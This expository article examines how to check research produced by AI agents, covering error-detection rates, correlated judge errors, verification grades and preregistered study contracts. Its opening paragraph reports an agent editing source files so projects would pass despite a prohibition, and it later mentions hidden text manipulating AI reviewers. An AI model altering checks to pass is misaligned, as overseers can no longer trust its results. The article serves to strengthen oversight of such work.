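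An agent with permission to run code may also be able to change it. In early tests, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the source files so that a project would pass, although its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues then restricted its access to the files and monitored them for changes. It is safer to give a checking agent a copy of the project and keep the original out of its reach.

### What 99% recall means

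The best published detection rate comes from economics. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, a University of Zurich project, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) measured how well language models find errors in papers on the effects of government policies. They wrote a list of error types called the CRED codebook and tested 80 configurations of models and software on papers with one planted error each. The first reasoning models, in early 2025, found about 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found five out of six, and in July OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%.

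Costs fell quickly too. The lowest price for finding half of the errors dropped about 90-fold in a year.

The 99% is recall, and a checker that flagged every sentence would have 100% recall, so we also need to know precision. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision separately by having an expert judge the reported errors, but they used the older Codex 5.5, so the 99% has no matching precision figure.

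Precision also depends on how common errors are. If a share π of claims is wrong, and the checker flags a share R of the wrong claims and a share f of the correct ones, then

precision = Rπ / (Rπ + f(1 − π))

Suppose five of a report's 100 claims are wrong. A checker with 99% recall and a 10% false alarm rate flags about five wrong claims and 9.5 correct ones, so its precision is 34%. If the false alarm rate is 1%, precision rises to 84%. For a person who has to investigate every alarm, lowering the false alarm rate this much matters far more than raising recall from 95% to 99%.

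Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that recall falls when a paper contains several errors, and agents' papers often do. The models' confidence also didn't match how often they were right, so a person can't safely skip the papers that a model is confident about.

Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones, because an error added to a sound paper often contradicts the rest of it. An agent that misunderstands its task from the start may instead write code, tables and text that all agree. The planted errors also have to fit the codebook, which Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott don't claim is complete. A harder test would use mistakes that agents made on their own, such as the wrong scores from the ScientistOne audit.

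Detection rates also vary widely between models. Torres (2026), in *No. 034* of the newsletter *The Hallway Track*, summarizes a test by Zubeldia and colleagues with 357 errors planted in real papers on astrophysics and machine learning. Detection rates differed by 50 percentage points between three leading models given the same papers and prompts. One model's 99% detection rate in economics therefore doesn't predict how many errors another model will find in a report on quantization.

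Human reviewers don't set a high standard for finding flaws. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) mentions a trial in which 221 reviewers for a medical journal looked for eight weaknesses inserted into a manuscript. They found two on average, and 16% found none.

Real errors also survive publication. Torres reports a World Bank audit of 110 articles in economics and political science that found substantive coding errors in 26. Yet 85% of the 110 were computationally reproducible, so at least nine articles with coding errors must have reproduced, even if every article that failed to reproduce had one too.

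### Shared blind spots

The main objection to using one language model to check another is that both may make the same mistake. Song cites Kim et al. (2025), who compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same answer about 60% of the time. If each had chosen at random among three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so better models don't automatically solve the problem.

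Adding more judges helps less when their votes are correlated. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families was worth only about two independent votes. By the formula for correlated model families, their average correlation was about 0.44. At that correlation, even a hundred judges would be worth fewer than 2.3 independent votes.

Giving agents different roles doesn't remove shared errors. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026) describes a protein design team that used one agent to coordinate, one to do the work and one to review it. The reviewer helped but couldn't guarantee correct results, because it shared assumptions with the other agents.

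One reply is that using a different method of checking matters more than using a different model. Suppose two models make the same sign error in GPTQ's compensation term. Each will approve the other's derivation, but the derivation will still fail a numerical comparison with the squared output error, because that test doesn't depend on either model's judgment of the sign.

The experiments so far fit this reply. Letting MechEvalAgent run code raised its agreement with experts from about 45% to more than 80%. In Song's experiment, replacing one of two Opus reviews with a different model's raised the share of errors found by 14 percentage points. But these figures measure different things, and neither study varied both the method and the model. A test of all four combinations of method and model on the same projects would be much better evidence.

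Checking with a different method, such as a test script, also has limits, because a model usually decides what to test and can build its own misunderstanding into the script, even into a reference computation. So it makes sense to have code test everything it can, and to ask a capable model from another developer what the tests miss.

### When judges disagree

Much of the evidence on agents' errors depends on AI judges, whose verdicts can differ a lot. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the 135 papers that GPT-6 Astra had graded for *Into the Unknown*. Opus used the same instructions and criteria as Astra, but different software and file permissions.

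| | Opus 5.5 passes | Opus 5.5 fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra passes | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Astra fails | 7 | 17 | 24 |
| Total | 12 | 18 | 30 |

The second judge passed twice as many papers. The two agreed on 22 of 30, or 73%, but some agreement would occur by chance. Judges who passed papers at random at these rates would both pass 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of them and both fail 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%, so they would agree on 56%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the judges cover:

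κ = (0.73 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.39

On this scale 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so 0.39 is modest. But when each judge graded the same papers again, it gave the same answer on at least 93% of the criteria. Rerunning a judge therefore tests its consistency but doesn't show whether it is right. Nobody determined which judge was right when they disagreed.

Both judges ranked the developers in the same order, with OpenAI's agents making the fewest errors. Opus was more lenient overall, and most lenient toward Anthropic's agents, but with only 30 papers the difference in its leniency between developers could be chance. One judge's comparison of agents is therefore somewhat more trustworthy than the percentage of papers it passes. A report of either result should name the judge.

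The choice of model and the wording of its instructions can have even larger effects when AI judges recommend whether to publish a paper. In *No. 032*, Torres (2026) reports that recommendations for the same papers varied sixfold between models. In another experiment Torres describes, one prompt change raised the acceptance rate more than fourfold. A submission can also contain hidden text that manipulates its reviewer, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*. Anyone who relies on an AI judge should settle its instructions in advance and test it on a few reports with known faults.

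Human checkers can be inconsistent too. When one of Alfaqeeh's annotators relabeled 20 reported numbers without seeing the original labels, only 15 labels stayed the same. The annotator changed the other five to a finding that the number came from the wrong source, which suggests they had become stricter. Two annotators working from written rules later agreed on 45 of 48 numbers, but one of them had first corrected four labels that broke the rules.

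### What still needs a person

AI checkers can recognize a conclusion that plainly contradicts the data. In one project that Bai and colleagues studied, an agent claimed to have found the parts of a model that mattered for a task. Removing those parts did 0.73 times as much damage as removing random parts. The AI checker, MechEvalAgent, pointed out the contradiction, while the human expert wrote only that the justification was insufficient.

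The checkers have more trouble with subtler problems of interpretation. Bai and colleagues found that the 20 failures only people noticed involved interpretation and scope. In one, the report presented a score from translation alone as an average over several tasks. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a similar pattern in 72 student research projects, where agents reliably caught faults in code and data but missed problems of interpretation and context.

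A person should first decide whether the experiment answers the question. Suppose someone wants to know whether a 4-bit model is still good enough to write software, and the agent reports that its perplexity on WikiText barely changed. Predicting Wikipedia text is a different task from writing working programs, so the result doesn't answer the question even if the formula, the code and the number are all correct. A rerun won't reveal this problem, because it only checks for errors in the run.

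Judging whether a question is worth asking is also hard to automate. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Automated evaluators agreed only weakly with the scientists' ratings. A small model trained on those ratings did up to 27% better than the leading models, so agreement may improve.

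A person should also read every null result, because agents often treat one as proof of no effect. The journal in the 936-agent experiment flagged exaggerated claims in about three quarters of its submissions. A program can flag any report that claims "no effect" without a confidence interval, but a person has to decide what size of effect is too small to matter. A 0.5% reduction in perplexity may be irrelevant to a hobbyist with one graphics card and valuable to a company that serves millions of users, so the same interval can justify dropping the method for the hobbyist and running more seeds for the company.

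## Grading and recording what was checked

Anyone making such a decision needs to know which parts of a report someone has checked, and how. The Zuse Institute rulebook has the agent give every claim one of three grades. *Research Agent Instructions*, a public copy of the rulebook's full instruction file, defines them:

- *Verified*: a verification script passes.
- *Partially verified*: the agent has checked some cases.
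- *Unverified*: there is no computational check.

The agent must label unverified claims in its report and add them to a to-do list. If an item stays open for three sessions, the agent must resolve it, escalate it, or delete it and note why.

The first two grades overlap, because nearly every numerical test covers only some cases. In the GPTQ project from Berlin, all five formula tests passed on small matrices, so the formulas were "verified" by the first definition and "partially verified" by the second. A script that compares a number with itself would also get the top grade. A grade is therefore useful only with a description of the check, as in "verified against a direct calculation on 32×64 matrices". It makes sense to use "verified" only when the checks cover the whole claim, and to narrow the claim when they don't.

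The grades also mean different things in different fields. According to the instruction file, computational checks work much better in linear algebra, probability and optimization than in abstract algebra or topology. A matrix formula is usually left unverified because nobody spent the few minutes a check would take, but a claim in topology may be hard to test with a script.

### A verification record, worked through

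In *The Agentic Researcher*, the GPTQ agent's verification record has five fields: what the agent tested, the method, the script's file name, the outcome and the status. The status is "Complete", which isn't one of the three grades. It means that the agent finished the check, which would also be true if the tests had failed.

The verification record also lacks the version of the code. Under the rulebook, the agent saves every experiment as a commit (a numbered snapshot of the code) in the version-control program Git, and the report's summary table has a column for the commit. The verification record should include it too, because a passing test applies only to the version of the code that ran. After a fix like the one to group quantization, the agent should repeat the formula tests and record the new commit.

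Here is a record for an invented claim:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What | "Ordering columns by expected rounding error lowers the perplexity of 4-bit language models by 4% compared with act-order" |
| Method | Formula compared with a direct calculation on 200 random matrices with five columns; full WikiText test on Qwen-1.5B, three fresh seeds per method |
| Script | verify_order.py, evaluate.py |
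| Code version | Commit 3f9c2e1 |
| Outcome | All 200 comparisons agree, and a planted sign error made the test fail; mean perplexity fell from 10.0 to 9.6, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between seeds |
| Status | Partially verified |

The status is correct but not very helpful, because a reader can't tell whether the doubt concerns the formula, the score or the other models. Splitting the claim into parts solves this:

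| Part of the claim | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The adjustment formula is correct | Verified on small matrices | It matches a direct calculation, and the test can fail |
| Perplexity fell from 10.0 to 9.6 on Qwen-1.5B | Partially verified | The agent ran the full test, but nobody else has recomputed the scores |
| The order helps 4-bit language models in general | Unverified | The agent tested one model from one family |
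| It helps because it handles the largest rounding errors first | Unverified | No experiment tested this explanation |

The lower grade is fairer for the second part until someone gets the same scores with another copy of the evaluator, because the agent controlled the evaluation script. The rulebook's definition would still allow the agent to call this part verified, since the script ran without an error.

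The evidence supports a longer version of the claim: "On Qwen-1.5B at 4 bits, the new column order lowered WikiText perplexity from 10.0 to 9.6 compared with act-order (three seeds per method); nobody has recomputed these scores independently or tested other models." Separate grades also help in deciding what to check next, because an independent recomputation would raise only the second grade, and runs on other model families would raise only the third.

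### The ladder of checks

Two claims that have each passed a check can still deserve different amounts of trust. Ding and colleagues rank kinds of checks on an eight-rung ladder. A check ranks higher if passing it is better evidence that the claim is true, and if it is harder for an agent to pass with a false claim. The table shows examples of the ladder applied to a report on quantization.

| Rung | Kind of check | Example |
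|---|---|---|
| 1 | Formal proof checked by software | Lean accepts a proof of the adjustment formula |
| 2 | Executable test | The formula matches a direct calculation |
| 3 | Physical measurement or simulator | The 4-bit model's power use, measured on a real graphics card |
| 4 | Comparison with a source | The cited paper does describe act-order that way |
| 5 | Stand-in measure or learned scoring model | A reward model prefers the 4-bit model's answers |
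| 6 | Judgment of a human expert | A researcher finds the explanation of the gain plausible |
| 7 | Agreement between agents, or logs | Three agents reach the same conclusion |
| 8 | The model's own opinion | The agent rates its own report as convincing |

Ding and colleagues find that most research by language-model agents relies heavily on rungs 4 to 8, unless the task comes with a proof checker, a test or a measurement.

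The claims in one report usually belong on different rungs because they differ in kind. When an agent proves a theorem in Lean, the proof is on rung 1. The claim that the formal statement means the same as the original conjecture is separate, and often only a model has judged it. An agent that fits an equation to data can test the equation's predictions on new data, which is rung 2. That test doesn't establish that the equation is the true physical law, because other equations may fit the same data equally well. In the invented record, the formula is on rung 2, but only the agent's own opinion supports the explanation for the gain. Ding and colleagues warn that the best-checked claim in a report often makes the others seem more credible.

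The ladder ranks kinds of checks, not how well someone carried them out. The scoring function that returned a perfect loss of 0.0 for any predictions was an executable test, but a faulty one. The order of the middle rungs is debatable. Ding and colleagues put source comparison above expert judgment, although they point out that a correctly cited source doesn't guarantee a correct conclusion. An expert may be the one to notice that the conclusion doesn't follow from the source. The ladder is more useful for finding the strongest check that suits a particular claim than for scoring whole reports.

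### What research systems disclose

Readers can confirm a grade only if they can get the material behind it. Ding and colleagues read the papers on 24 research systems in full and noted what each had released or disclosed:

| Released or disclosed | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 20 of 24 | 83% |
| Prompts | 17 of 24 | 71% |
| How the developers selected results | 16 of 24 | 67% |
| Seeds or execution traces | 9 of 24 | 38% |
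| Any method for checking that ideas are new | 9 of 24 | 38% |

An execution trace is a step-by-step record of what the agent did. Only two of the 24 systems released both seeds and traces, so the 38% is a high estimate of how many runs an outsider could reconstruct. The 83% may also be too high, because Ding and colleagues didn't test whether the released code still runs.

With only 24 systems, the exact percentages are uncertain. If the systems were a random selection, the 95% confidence interval would be 64% to 93% for code and 21% to 57% for seeds or traces, so the gap between the two is unlikely to be due to chance.

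The coding is also partly subjective. When another coder classified ten of the systems, the two coders agreed on 90% of the classifications for released material but only 60% for result selection and novelty checks. The second coder had read only the abstracts, which seldom mention such details, so these rates may overstate the disagreement. Even so, the figures for code and seeds are more reliable than those for selection and novelty.

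### Fixing the plan before the run

Even complete logs can't show what the agent was supposed to do. Suppose a project folder contains no results for Gemma. If the plan called for Llama only, nothing is missing, but if it called for five model families including Gemma, the agent either skipped Gemma or left out a bad result. The folder looks the same in both cases. Waks and Glocker (2026), in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, use an argument of this kind to propose study contracts, which a person approves before the run. The agent can read the contract and suggest changes, but it can't approve them.

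A study contract fixes the question, the data, the methods being compared, the measures and decision rules, the expected runs, the evidence each claim needs, and how the agent may change course. If the contract lists 24 runs and 20 succeed, the report must account for all 24, and retries don't count as additional runs. If evidence is missing, the claim must be narrower. In the quantization example, a report without results from a second model family could still make a claim about Qwen, but not about language models in general.

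Waks and Glocker planted one fault in each of eight study packages and showed each package separately to 18 AI models, without the approved plan. Between 16 and 18 models noticed each fault that left a contradiction in the files, such as unequal training budgets for two methods. Only two noticed the missing description of the data split, and only one noticed the missing results file. No model called a faulty package clean. A simple program with access to the plan caught all eight faults, but the comparison was unfair because the program also had a rule written for each fault and the models were told to abstain if they lacked information. Still, the test illustrates that a reviewer without the plan is unlikely to notice an omission.

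Software can enforce a plan. *SlowLab* (2026), a benchmark of agents on long series of experiments, froze its sample size, statistical tests, prompts and code in advance. It recorded each file's hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. The run could not start unless all 167 hashes matched.

The plan should include an acceptance rule specific enough to prevent disputes afterwards. For the column order, the rule could be to accept it if mean perplexity over three fresh seeds is at least 1% lower than with act-order on four of five named families, and no more than 1% higher on the fifth.

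*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can work this way. An agent must preregister its plan for testing a published social science claim, recording the hypothesis, data and analysis before running anything. It then checks whether a new sample shows a statistically significant effect in the same pattern as the original. Human researchers had already run preregistered replications of all 19 studies, and 14 met their criteria for success. An agent that always answered "replicated" would therefore be right 74% of the time, which is a good reason to grade the plan and the analysis as well, as the benchmark does. A real effect may also fail the significance test if the new sample is small.

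Recording a prediction before an experiment also makes a surprising result more credible. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), the researchers expected that a solution by OpenAI's Codex would not work on new data, but its core algorithm transferred best. They had registered their hypotheses before that experiment, so readers have less reason to suspect them of inventing the explanation afterwards.

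Plans sometimes have to change during a study. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) reports that its researchers decided to count a pilot as their first run after they had seen the results of three others. Disclosing the change and its timing lets readers judge whether it favored the agent.

### Reporting the attempt to refute a claim

A fixed plan is especially important when an agent analyzes existing data, because the agent can try many reasonable analyses within minutes. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two agents data from the same US health survey and required both to use defensible methods. One had to show that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other had to show that there is no link.

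Both agents succeeded. For every additional 10 nmol/L of vitamin D, the first agent found a depression score 0.045 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.023 to 0.068 points lower. The second found a score 0.005 points higher, with an interval from 0.050 points lower to 0.060 points higher. The agents reached opposite conclusions, but their results are compatible because the first agent's estimate lies inside the second agent's interval. The second analysis was too imprecise to rule out the small effect the first one found.

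Fa and Culjak propose treating a result as incomplete until it comes with the best attempt to refute it. Under that standard, the first agent would also have had to look for and report an analysis in which the link disappears. For the column order, the comparison with several random orders would serve as the attempted refutation.

### The burden on exploratory work

One objection is that records and fixed plans hinder exploration. In the Berlin pruning project, for example, a strict plan to repair the original method would have ruled out the rescaling that the agent discovered along the way.

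Waks and Glocker reply that the contract should fix the rules for changing the plan instead of the plan itself. For example, it could let the agent try any column order within 100 GPU-hours but require it to stop after ten failures in a row. If the agent goes beyond those rules, its work counts as exploratory and its claims get a lower status. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) describes a similar contract for brain-imaging research, which lists the permitted analyses, the maximum number of rounds, the conditions for calling in a person, and the intended and achieved levels of validation.

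No one yet knows whether such contracts improve research. Waks and Glocker have built only part of their system and haven't tested its effect on agents' work. They also warn that an agent rewarded for staying within its contract may propose trivial studies that are easy to complete.

Fa and Culjak argue that the burden is now small because an agent can generate attempts at refutation as easily as it can generate the analysis. That is true when the agent is reanalyzing a dataset or filling in a record, but not when the work requires a large training run or hours of a person's reading. A reasonable compromise is to keep brief records during exploration and require an approved plan only for the run that will settle the question. Brief records also help the agent, which can hold only a limited amount of text in its working memory and otherwise loses earlier results.

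### Before paying for the full benchmark

A full benchmark of 30 evaluations takes 240 GPU-hours if each takes eight. Someone deciding whether to fund this can ask the questions below. If the answer to the second or third is no, they should wait to fund it, because those checks take only seconds or minutes.

1. *What exactly is the claim?* It should fit in one sentence that includes the method, the baseline, the models and the expected gain.
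2. *Has every formula passed a test that can fail?* Ask for the script, its output, the result with a planted error and the code version.
3. *Does the program work from start to finish?* It should have completed a tier 1 run, including scoring and saving, and reproduced a known baseline score.
4. *Is the largest possible gain worth the cost?* Ask for an estimate of the best case, and whether any early results come from models above the minimum decision scale.
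5. *Has the agent logged every attempt?* The log should include crashes, retries and abandoned variants.
6. *Has a person approved the plan?* It should name the model families, seeds, expected runs and acceptance rule.
7. *Who will recompute the scores?* Name that person now, and make sure the run saves the predictions, seeds and logs they will need.
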